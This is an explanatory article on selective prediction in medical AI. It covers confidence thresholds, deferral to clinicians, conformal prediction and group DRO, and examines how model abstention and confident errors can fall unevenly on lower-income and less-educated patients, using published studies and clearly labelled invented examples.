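# Equity effects of selective prediction in healthcare: how model abstention can shift errors and burdens onto lower-income and less-educated patients

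## What selective prediction is and how it is used in medicine

In selective prediction, a model gives a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold. When the output is a category, such as "disease" or "no disease", researchers call this selective classification. Withholding a prediction is called abstention, and passing the case on to a person or another test is called deferral. Developers have applied selective prediction to mammograms, biopsies, chest X-rays and sepsis alerts, mostly because the predictions the model does make are more accurate on average. The remaining errors, and the extra visits that follow an abstention, may still fall more heavily on patients with less money or less schooling, but few studies have examined whether they do.

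### A case from record to fallback

A hypothetical patient comes to a clinic short of breath, with an undiagnosed pleural effusion (excess fluid around a lung). A model classifies her chest X-ray as "negative" with a confidence score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is usually the largest of the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers. The clinic's threshold is 0.8, so the model abstains and the X-ray goes to a radiologist. The figures come from a worked example by the Stanford AI Lab, in which the withheld prediction was wrong. Abstention spares the patient a missed diagnosis if the radiologist sees the fluid.

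The fallback is whatever decides the case after the model abstains. The Stanford AI Lab treats this step as easy because a doctor takes over and makes the diagnosis. This is reasonable if a radiologist is on duty and the patient is still in the building. If the film waits until the next day, the patient has to come back, perhaps taking two buses and losing a shift's pay, and some patients will not return. The deferral burden, which the model's accuracy figures don't include, is the delay, travel, cost and lost follow-up that a deferred patient bears.

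Some systems do not specify what staff should do when the model abstains. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues describe one in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). Their model, COMPOSER, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs in response to infection. It first compares the patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the data resemble neither closely enough, because values are missing or the patient is unlike those in the training data, the output is "indeterminate". Across six cohorts from intensive care and emergency departments, 75–86% of the prediction windows passed this check. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low risk score, and suggest that some cases might call for more laboratory tests.

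*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes the hospital version, which draws on the patient's record every hour and applies an alert threshold chosen to catch 80% of sepsis cases. A later system, described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, sends scores in a high-uncertainty range to a language-model tool that considers 19 possible conditions. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) points out that recent studies of abstention in medical language models do not distinguish between the actions that could follow. These actions can differ greatly for the patient, who might answer another question on the spot or be referred across town.

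### Coverage, selective error and calibration

Suppose the clinic runs its model on 1,000 X-rays (the figures are invented). The model answers 800 and abstains on 200, so its coverage is 80%. Of the 800 answers, 40 are wrong, so its selective error is 5%. If the clinic had forced the model to answer on every X-ray, 100 answers would have been wrong, an error rate of 10%.

The other 60 errors were among the 200 films that now go to the radiologist. If the radiologist misreads 20 of those films, total error over all patients is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If the radiologist misreads 60, total error is back at 10%, and 200 patients have waited without any reduction in errors. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in businesses, argues for this reason that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable.

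Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective error. How well this works depends on calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given at a confidence of 0.9, a calibrated model gets about 90 right. A model that gets only 75 right is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept all 100 answers even though only 75% are right. A model can be calibrated over all patients but not within a group, because overconfidence for some patients can offset underconfidence for others.

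### Chow's rule and the cost of abstaining

The standard rule for setting the abstention threshold comes from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces most later work to these papers. Under Chow's rule, a model abstains when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer a loss of 0 and an abstention a loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c.

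*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of c = 0.2. With that value, a diagnostic model answers "positive" when the probability of disease is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. For the woman with the effusion, a confidence of 0.7 implies an expected error cost of 0.3, more than the 0.2 for abstaining, so her case goes to the radiologist. However, the p in the rule is a true probability, and the model supplies only an estimate. If the model is poorly calibrated, the rule can lead to the wrong decision.

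In its usual form, the rule also assumes that abstention has the same cost for everybody. This does little harm in Chow's 1957 paper, which was about machines that recognise characters, because each rejected letter takes a clerk about the same amount of time. Patients differ much more. Suppose deferral costs 0.1 for a salaried patient who lives beside the hospital and 0.3 for an hourly-paid patient who lives two hours away. Their thresholds under Chow's rule would be 0.9 and 0.7. A clinic that uses 0.8 for both will defer the distant patient at a confidence of 0.75, even though deferral costs her more than the risk of error, and will answer for the nearby patient at 0.85, even though a second look would have been worthwhile. The mathematics allows the cost to vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x) for this reason.

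Poorer patients should not necessarily have lower thresholds. A threshold of 0.7 spares the distant patient some journeys but exposes her to more wrong answers. She would be better off if the clinic could remove the journey instead, for example by doing a second test at the same visit. Chow's rule takes the penalty for abstaining as given. The more recent *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) counts more of that penalty by including the expense of human review and the expert's error rate, but neither covers the patient's fare or lost pay.

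### Three designs of abstention

The simplest design fixes a confidence threshold in advance and applies it to every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from German breast screening, covering 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious and left about 42% unclassified. Radiologists still read every examination, so abstention mainly affected how long they spent on each one. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds for an unclassified one.

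Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. The subgroup results cover age, breast density and screening round, none of which is a proxy for income or education.

Learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with a system trained to decide whether the model or the human should handle each case, based on data about how each has performed. The model may keep a case it finds hard if the human would probably do worse. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), an early paper on the method, models trained this way were more accurate at every deferral rate than models that only rejected uncertain cases. Google DeepMind (2023) proposed CoDoC, a medical system that uses the same principle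 to choose between a predictive model and a clinician.

The gain is less certain with real readers. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested the method on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read. The AI alone and classic learning to defer were each right 92.0% of the time, and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could also pass the film to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestions. The team had to pool the radiologists into a single average reader, which obscures the individual differences that the method is meant to use. Classic learning to defer beat both the AI and the radiologists on two larger collections, but there the researchers simulated the AI's answers. Sun and colleagues define the goal as the lowest expected cost for the whole system, with a cost of deferral that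 can differ from case to case. That deferral cost could include the patient's own burden if someone measured it.

The remaining design is based on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers. For each possible answer, it measures how unusual the new case would look compared with earlier cases whose answers are known, and it keeps the answer if the case would not look too unusual. With a tolerated error of 5%, the set contains the true answer 95% of the time, a rate called the set coverage, as long as new patients resemble the earlier ones. When there are two possible answers, the model makes a prediction if the set contains only one and refers the case to a person if it contains both.

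Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied selective prediction to prostate biopsies. Among 794 test samples, the conformal version made 1 error in detecting cancer, compared with 14 for the same AI without conformal prediction, and flagged 175 samples (22%) for human review. It flagged 28% of the benign samples and 14% of the cancers, so abstentions were uneven even within one laboratory. On samples from a different scanner or laboratory, the error-rate guarantee no longer held.

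Set coverage is easy to mistake for the accuracy of the answers that the clinic acts on. A set with both answers always contains the truth, so the errors all collect in the remaining sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate among one-answer sets for the two-answer case:

error among one-answer sets = (tolerated error − share of empty sets) ÷ share of one-answer sets

If the tolerated error is 5%, no sets are empty, and half the patients get one-answer sets, then 10% of those answers are wrong. We can infer from the formula that groups with the same set coverage can have different selective errors. For example, if two groups both have 95% coverage and no empty sets, but one gets one-answer sets 80% of the time and the other 50%, their selective errors are 6.25% and 10%.

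*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, where a case could plausibly belong to more than one category, from novelty rejection, where the training data held few similar cases. A set with two answers is an ambiguity rejection, while an empty set is a novelty rejection, as are COMPOSER's indeterminate results. Novelty matters for equity because risk estimates are less certain for people whom the development data represent poorly (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). Whether lower-income patients are among them depends on who was included in the data.

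### How researchers record socioeconomic position

Socioeconomic position is a person's standing by income, education, housing or occupation, and the direct way to record it is to ask. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024) collected education level from 865 French adults and tested abstention and fairness in a model that screens speech for signs of depression and other conditions. Performance varied considerably with education. On average, the result for the worst-served education group was 0.47 times the overall result, where 1 would mean equal performance. But the study measured abstention only across all participants and measured the education gap without abstention, so it cannot show who got no answer. The test set included only eight people without a diploma, too few for a firm estimate.

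Medical records often lack income and education, so researchers use the patient's home address instead. The US Area Deprivation Index combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing, and ranks small areas called block groups from 1 to 100, with 100 the most disadvantaged. The English Index of Multiple Deprivation ranks neighbourhoods of roughly 1,500 residents, with rank 1 the most deprived. It covers seven domains and gives income and employment the most weight. Because health is one of the domains, using the index to study health outcomes is somewhat circular.

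Both indices describe a place, so a cleaner who rents a room in a wealthy district is classed as well off and a surgeon who lives in a poor one as deprived. The HOUSES index is meant to be closer to the individual because it describes the dwelling. Patten, Juhn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rural–urban health disparities for mood disorders and obesity in a midwestern community* that it matches the patient's address to public property records and adds up four standardised features: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and estimated building value. A higher score means a higher socioeconomic position. They prefer it because area measures misclassify many individuals. However, it can't score a patient without a fixed address, and it may overstate the position of families who share a large house. Random misclassification tends to shrink the measured difference between groups, so a study that finds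 no gap by postcode may have missed one by income.

### Confident errors and the burden of abstention

A patient can come to harm through a wrong answer that the model gives confidently, in which case there may be no second look, or through a withheld answer and the wait and travel that follow. For the model as a whole, a higher threshold usually trades fewer confident errors for more deferrals. Between groups there need be no such trade. Here are the 1,000 invented patients again, divided by income:

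| | Higher income | Lower income | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Answered by the model | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Coverage | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Selective error | 4.1% | 10% | 5% |
| Deferred | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The lower-income group has more than twice the selective error and more than twice the deferral rate of the higher-income group, and the column for all patients does not show either difference. This can happen when a model has poorer information about one group and its confidence score only partly reflects this.

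The Stanford AI Lab has observed that abstention can widen accuracy gaps on real data, though between groups defined by features such as the presence of a chest drain, not by income. Deferring to a clinician also does not reliably prevent errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), citing Jabbour and colleagues, reports that clinicians who learn that a model has abstained miss more diagnoses than clinicians working without a model, so a patient may make the second trip and still be misdiagnosed.

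## How one confidence threshold can widen accuracy gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested abstention on five datasets. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five, but the accuracy gaps between groups grew, and on one dataset accuracy fell for the worst-served group. These results may seem surprising, because abstention might be expected to help the worst-served patients most. If abstaining raises average accuracy, the model must be withholding a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, and the group with the lowest accuracy has the highest proportion of wrong answers to withhold.

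### Five datasets with a misleading feature

Each dataset contains a spurious correlation, meaning that some feature usually accompanies the right answer without being evidence for it. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, most of the waterbirds in the training images appear over water. A model can score well by recognising the background, but it then fails on waterbirds on land. Jones and colleagues grouped examples by both the true answer and the misleading feature. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

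| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Usual worst group | Worst-group accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photographs) | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photographs) | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 chest X-rays) | Pleural effusion or not | Support device, such as a chest drain | Effusion without a device | Mixed |
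| CivilComments (448,000 online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words | "Neither" pairs with a negation word | Rises slowly |

Most of these groups were rare in training. Blond men appeared in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training photographs, and waterbirds on land appeared in 56 of the 4,795 training images in the Waterbirds dataset.

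The models were trained in the standard way, to minimise average error over all examples, with no information about groups. The team mainly measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its top answer, known as softmax response. They repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each prediction ten times with random parts of the network switched off and assigns high confidence when the answer's probability barely changes. The patterns were similar but slightly worse with dropout. The worst group's accuracy fell more clearly on Waterbirds and improved much less on the X-rays.

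On CelebA, the more confident the model was about a blond man, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the three mixed datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose over some threshold ranges and fell over others. The result was mildest on MultiNLI. As abstention reduced average coverage from 100% to 50%, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20, but someone checking only whether every group had improved would miss this.

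### Untreated fluid around the lung

The X-ray dataset is the medical example. Doctors often treat a pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lung, with a chest drain. The drain is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to look for it instead of the fluid. The model then does well on patients who already have a drain but badly on patients without one, who may still be waiting for a diagnosis.

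Jones and colleagues built CheXpert-device from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They selected training images so that 90% had either both a support device and an effusion or neither. About 5% of the training images (5,467 of 112,100) showed an effusion without a device. This selection made the misleading correlation stronger than in the full collection, so the results show how the failure happens but can't be used to estimate its size in a hospital.

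Abstention did little to help the untreated patients. According to the team's plain-language account for the Stanford AI Lab, the worst group's accuracy on the three mixed datasets rose by at most 10 points before the models were answering too few cases for reliable estimates. Both confidence scores were too high on the worst groups' wrong answers.

For example, a model that has learned to look for drains will answer "negative" with high confidence when a film doesn't show one, even if that answer is wrong. If the wrong "negative" for the woman in the earlier example had come with a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.7, the clinic would have accepted it, perhaps without a second look. A threshold high enough to catch that error would also withhold many correct answers about other people.

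The dataset's groups do not indicate patients' income. Lower-income patients would be over-represented in the untreated group if they were X-rayed before treatment more often than other patients. This inference is plausible, but Jones and colleagues did not test it.

### The margin and selective accuracy

To explain the patterns, Jones and colleagues combined confidence and correctness into one number, the margin. It equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if the answer is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin, and a low-confidence answer, right or wrong, has a margin near zero.

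For this purpose they put confidence on a scale that starts at zero. With two possible answers, where p is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer:

confidence = ½ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 becomes a confidence of 0, 0.8 becomes 0.69, and 0.88 becomes 1. The conversion keeps the cases in the same order, so the model defers the same patients. The woman with the effusion has a margin of −0.42 because the model assigned a probability of 0.7 to a wrong answer.

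Let F(x) be the share of a group's cases with a margin of x or less, and let t be the confidence threshold. The model gives a right answer when the margin is above t, which happens in a share 1 − F(t) of cases. It gives a wrong answer when the margin is below −t, which happens in a share F(−t). It abstains on everything in between. Group coverage is the sum of the two shares, and selective accuracy, which is 1 minus the selective error, is the right answers divided by all answers:

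selective accuracy at threshold t = (1 − F(t)) ÷ (F(−t) + 1 − F(t))

When the model never abstains, t is 0 and the formula reduces to 1 − F(0), the ordinary accuracy. Raising the threshold removes a band of cases on both sides of zero. Accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how many right and wrong answers lie outside the band, which can differ between groups even though the threshold is the same.

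### A worked example with three groups

Suppose the margins in each of three invented groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups differ only in their average margin. The clinic sets a threshold of 1 for everyone, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
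| Accuracy with no abstention | 84.1% | 61.8% | 42.1% |
| Share of cases answered correctly at threshold 1 | 50.0% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of cases answered wrongly at threshold 1 | 2.3% | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| Group coverage | 52% | 34% | 33% |
| Selective accuracy | 95.6% | 71.4% | 35.2% |
| Wrong answers that abstention removed | 86% | 75% | 63% |
| Right answers that abstention removed | 41% | 61% | 73% |

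Abstention makes the model's answers more accurate for both groups, A and B, but the accuracy gap between them grows from 22 to 24 percentage points. The relative difference in error rates grows much more. An answer for a patient in group B is 2.4 times as likely to be wrong as one for a patient in group A before abstention, and 6.6 times as likely afterward.

Group B also gets fewer answers, because the clinic defers 66% of patients in group B and 48% in group A. Out of 1,000 patients in each group, 97 in group B still receive wrong answers, compared with 23 in group A.

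In group C, the threshold lowers accuracy from 42% to 35%. The model's wrong answers for this group often have high confidence scores, so the threshold removes 73% of the right answers but only 63% of the wrong ones.

### When abstention raises or lowers a group's accuracy

Jones and colleagues proved a general version of this pattern (their Proposition 1) for margins whose distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of F is concave up to the mean, which rules out distributions with unusually heavy tails. Normal distributions meet this condition. For such margins, a group's selective accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if its accuracy was at least 50% before abstention, and falls steadily if it was below 50%.

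The proof compares the fraction of the remaining wrong answers that a slightly higher threshold removes with the fraction of the remaining right answers it removes. Accuracy rises only if the fraction of wrong answers removed is larger. This happens with a symmetric bell curve centred above zero, because the wrong answers lie in the thinner tail. If the curve is centred below zero, the right answers lie in the thinner tail and are removed faster, so accuracy falls.

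Under the same rule, average accuracy can rise while the worst group's accuracy falls. If two equally large groups have normally distributed margins with the same spread, overall accuracy can be above 50% while one group's accuracy is below 50%. Each increase in the threshold then raises average accuracy but lowers the accuracy of the answers that group still receives. This matches CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy started below 50%.

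The mixed datasets are harder to explain. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups' accuracy started above 50%, but their margins had a longer tail on the side of confident errors. Proposition 1 doesn't cover lopsided distributions. Jones and colleagues extended it to some of them, but not to ones like these, and they left open why accuracy rises and then falls.

The 50% figure is harder to apply to income groups because they contain both sick and healthy patients. In CheXpert-device, everyone in the worst group has an effusion, so the group's accuracy is the share of effusions that the model detects. An income group's overall accuracy on a yes-or-no question will rarely be below 50%, but a model could easily miss more than half of the disease among its sick members. We can infer that a higher threshold might improve overall accuracy for lower-income patients while raising the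 share of missed cases among sick patients who receive an answer.

### Comparing a threshold with even-handed abstention

Groups that start at different accuracies may change by different amounts under any rule, so a wider gap in percentage points doesn't by itself show that the threshold treats a group badly. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each model with a group-agnostic reference. At each threshold, the reference keeps as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the model does. It selects them at random from all the right and wrong answers the model would have given without abstaining, so every group keeps the same fraction of its right answers and the same fraction of its wrong ones.

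In the earlier example of groups A and B, with 1,000 patients each, the model gives 1,459 right answers and 541 wrong ones without abstention. A threshold of 1 keeps about 742 (51%) of the right answers and 120 (22%) of the wrong ones. If both groups kept these fractions, A's accuracy would be 92% and B's would be 79%, with about 314 right answers and 84 wrong ones in B. Under the actual threshold, A's accuracy is 96% and B's is 71%. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but A gets more of the benefit under the actual threshold.

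A clinic could not use the group-agnostic reference to decide when a model should abstain, because the reference depends on knowing which answers are right. It is a modest standard for judging real methods, since it requires only that abstentions be spread evenly. Jones and colleagues also calculated a "Robin Hood" reference, which removes wrong answers from the worst group first and right answers from the best group first. On the worst group, the real models performed substantially below even the group-agnostic reference, which was itself far below the Robin Hood reference.

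Two further results explain why the group-agnostic standard is hard to meet. Proposition 3 gives a necessary condition for the worst group to match or beat the reference at every threshold, assuming that the accuracies start between 50% and 100%. When the threshold first rises from zero, it must remove at least as large a fraction of the worst group's errors as of the other groups' errors. A group with 2.4 times the error rate therefore needs at least 2.4 times as many cases close to zero confidence, relative to its size. Group B has only about 1.6 times as many as group A, so it fails the condition. A larger initial accuracy gap makes the condition harder to meet.

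Proposition 4 applies when the two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution, except that the worst group's is shifted towards error. The worst group then does no better than the reference at any threshold. Groups A and B are an example, and the worst-group and average margins on CheXpert-device were also roughly shifted copies of each other.

A group can avoid this result if its margins are less spread out than other groups', because its errors then have margins close to zero, where a threshold can remove them. Jones and colleagues simulated pairs of groups with normally distributed margins, varying the average and spread of the worse-performing group's margins. A minority of the combinations did better than the reference.

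These results start from an existing accuracy gap, so they matter for lower-income patients wherever a model is already less accurate for them. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) summarises work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that chest X-ray models more often missed findings in patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The claim that a confidence threshold would widen that gap is an inference, though a reasonable one.

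### Training on the worst group's loss

If large gaps before abstention lead to larger gaps after it, one remedy is to close them during training. Jones and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, over all examples. Group DRO calculates the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

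group DRO loss = the largest value, over all groups, of the average loss within the group

A model can no longer make up for failures on a rare group by doing well on a common one. In the X-ray task, it has to reduce its errors on images that show an effusion but no drain, even though these are only 5% of the training images.

Models trained this way had much smaller accuracy gaps before abstention. When they abstained, worst-group accuracy rose consistently, at about the pace of the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The worst group's margins also became much more like the average, even though the training objective does not include confidence. The few exceptions included two MultiNLI groups, where accuracy dropped when the model answered very few cases. The team inspected the 20 highest-confidence examples in those groups and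 found that 17 were mislabeled, so much of the apparent drop came from errors in the data.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for new patients. To use it to improve equity by income or education, a hospital would have to know the income or schooling of each patient in its training data. If the hospital used a neighbourhood index instead, the method would protect residents of deprived areas but might not help poor patients elsewhere. Some newer methods infer groups from the data, including two that *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes. These methods search for misleading correlations, and the groups they find may not correspond to income.

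The remedy may also depend on why a model performs poorly for a group. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared training methods designed to address uneven performance across groups. These methods consistently outperformed ordinary training when the problem was a spurious correlation, as it was in all five datasets above. They helped only slightly when a group was under-represented in the training data, and barely at all when it was absent. If a model performs poorly for lower-income patients because the data include few of them, group DRO may help less than it did in Jones and colleagues' tests.

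Results on medical images are uneven too. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, compared ordinary training with group DRO and with training on equal numbers of images from each group. They then gradually removed the most uncertain predictions. On brain scans from patients with and without Alzheimer's disease, models trained with group DRO predicted clinical scores best, and their gap between age groups shrank as uncertain cases were removed. On skin lesions, group DRO improved accuracy for the common diagnoses, but the age gap did not close completely and grew slightly for some rare diagnoses.

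Balancing the data was less successful. For skin lesions, it reduced the initial age gap but lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap widened again as uncertain cases were removed. A model that appears fair when it handles every case can therefore become less fair once a clinic lets it abstain.

### What later studies confirm and qualify

Jones and colleagues did not study any groups defined by income or education. They measured only the accuracy of the answers the models gave, and they left the harm from abstention and unequal coverage between groups to future work.

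In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) repeated part of the test on three newer models that classify images by comparing them with written descriptions. On Waterbirds, they ran each model with two kinds of description. With a standard confidence score and a target coverage of 80%, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of the six combinations. For one model, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with a reference of 22.7%.

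Their results also fit the 50% rule. When the descriptions contained only "waterbird" or "landbird", one model was wrong about most of the worst group, and its error rate there rose from 73.0% to 78.6% as the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%. The effect is not universal, since the worst group was not clearly worse off than under the reference on NICO++, a collection of everyday objects photographed in settings such as grass or dim light. Sahoo and colleagues warn against applying their findings to people because their groups are image backgrounds.

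In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues used US census data to predict who has a high income. Abstaining on the least certain 20% of cases raised the accuracy of one type of model from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners it wrongly labelled as low earners fell only for white men and rose for the other groups. The gap in this error rate between white men and Black women reached 40 percentage points. The study shows the effect for race and sex but does not measure it for poorer people, because income was the outcome being predicted and these errors concerned high earners.

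In the closest medical counterpart, *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021), overall performance improved as the model rejected more mammograms with high uncertainty, but the disparity between racial groups tended to grow. The size of the effect depended on how uncertainty was measured, and the disparity was most stable when the measure was the variance of repeated predictions. The choice of confidence score can therefore matter as well as the threshold.

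Some researchers have built on Jones and colleagues' result by designing training methods around a fairness condition called sufficiency, including for models that predict a number. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the result to argue that a formally neutral uncertainty threshold can have discriminatory effects under UK law. It attributes the loss of accuracy in badly served groups to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. The margin analysis suggests that the loss comes instead from confident errors, which remain after a threshold removes the uncertain ones. Concentrated uncertainty explains why a group is deferred more often. Group B in the worked example has both problems, but a real group might have only one, and the remedies would differ.

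Mehta and colleagues' skin-lesion results show that abstention can also narrow a gap. When a model with ordinary training made a prediction for every case, its accuracy differed considerably between patients aged 60 and over and younger patients. As the researchers removed more of the uncertain predictions, accuracy rose in both groups and the overall gap shrank, because the model was usually less confident about its extra errors in the worse-served group. Whether a threshold helps or harms lower-income patients should likewise depend on how confident the model is when it is wrong about them.

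## How incomplete records lead to abstention or confident error

Clinical models usually rely on medical records, which tend to have more gaps for lower-income patients. A gap can lower or raise a model's confidence. If the software registers that a test result is missing, confidence should fall and the model may abstain. If the missing item is a diagnosis that no doctor made, the record looks like a healthy person's, and the model may answer "no disease" with high confidence. Researchers have measured gaps in records and error rates by income or education, but the link between those gaps and abstention is still an inference.

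### From fewer visits to a confidence score

A patient who sees a doctor less often has fewer test results and diagnoses on file. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) predicted dementia in two cohorts from Olmsted County, Minnesota. For each person, they counted how many of five years had no recorded visit. In the larger cohort, people in the most deprived areas averaged 0.71 years without a recorded visit, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. In the smaller cohort, people in the lowest quarter of the HOUSES index, which rates a patient's home, averaged 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the others. One of the five comparisons showed the opposite pattern, with people in the smaller cohort who lived in poorer areas by the state deprivation ranking having slightly fewer years without a visit.

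These differences are small partly because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone with no record at all in the five years and drew their larger cohort from a project that links residents' medical records. Without such a link, a patient who changes clinics may have had the right test, but the new clinic's software can't use the result.

Missed diagnoses leave the patient's own record incomplete. They also put wrong labels in the training data, because researchers often treat a person without a diagnosis code as a person without the disease.

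Small samples are another problem. Only 1,095 of the 19,572 people in the larger Minnesota cohort (6%) lived in the most deprived areas by the national ranking. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty caused by a model's limited knowledge. Having few training examples increases the second kind, but an ordinary confidence score may not reflect it. A model trained mainly on better-off patients can apply the patterns it learned from them to everyone with the same high confidence.

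Much also depends on how developers handle missing values. Liu and colleagues added five yes-or-no inputs, one for each year, to mark the years without a visit. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) replaced missing numbers with the median, so the model treated a patient without a test result as having a typical one. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) removed every patient with a missing value from the data for its warfarin dose model. This is common, but it leaves no way to find out how the model would treat such patients.

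Marking a gap in a record does not guarantee that the model's confidence will fall. In the larger Minnesota cohort, people who went on to receive a dementia diagnosis had averaged 76 visits over the five years, compared with 56 for the others. A model can learn from this to treat few visits as a sign of health, which would be wrong for someone who stays away because of the cost or the lost pay.

### A missing blood test

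A hypothetical warehouse worker with diabetes has changed clinics twice in two years. His new clinic uses a model to screen for kidney disease. If the model had a recent blood test, it would estimate his probability of disease at about 0.05 or about 0.90, depending on the result. But his last result is at his old clinic. Among similar patients without a test, 35% have kidney disease, so the model's best prediction is "no kidney disease", with a confidence of 0.65. This is below the clinic's threshold of 0.8, so the model abstains and the clinic asks him to come back for a blood test.

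The abstention is correct, but he has to make an extra trip and may lose a shift's pay. A better-off patient who had stayed with one clinic would probably have avoided both.

Suppose instead that the developers had filled the blank with the median result, which is normal. The model would treat him as if he had tested normal and answer "no kidney disease" with a confidence of 0.95. He would keep his shift, but 35% of patients in his position would have kidney disease that the model had missed. The same missing result can therefore lead to abstention or a confident error, depending on how the developers chose to handle missing values.

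### An illness that nobody recorded

The second invented patient is a 72-year-old cleaner who has had memory problems for two years and has not mentioned them to a doctor. Her record shows two visits for blood pressure. No one ordered a memory test, so the record has no blank field where a result should be.

Suppose 1,000 higher-income and 1,000 lower-income patients have records like hers. In each group, 100 have dementia, but doctors have diagnosed 80 of them in the higher-income group and only 40 in the lower-income group. Developers train a model on these diagnoses, and it can tell the groups apart by postcode.

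| | Higher income | Lower income |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with this kind of record | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who have dementia | 100 | 100 |
| People with a recorded diagnosis | 80 | 40 |
| Model's confidence in "no dementia" | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Errors visible in the records | 80 | 40 |
| Actual errors if the model answers "no dementia" for all | 100 | 100 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the model answers "no dementia" for all 2,000 patients and misses everyone who has it. At 0.95, it still answers "no dementia" for the lower-income group but abstains on the higher-income group, whose members may then get a memory test. The two groups have the same actual risk, but the missing diagnoses have made the model more confident about the lower-income patients.

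Raising the threshold to 0.97 would defer all 2,000. No threshold can pick out the cleaner, because she has the same score as 900 healthy people in her group. Correct diagnoses in the training data would not solve this either. The model's confidence would then be 0.90 for both groups, which is accurate on average, but its prediction for her would still be wrong. In the margin analysis, she has a large negative margin.

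Checking the model against recorded diagnoses would also be misleading. Its measured error rate is 8% for higher-income patients and 4% for lower-income patients, so it appears to work better for the group with more undiagnosed illness.

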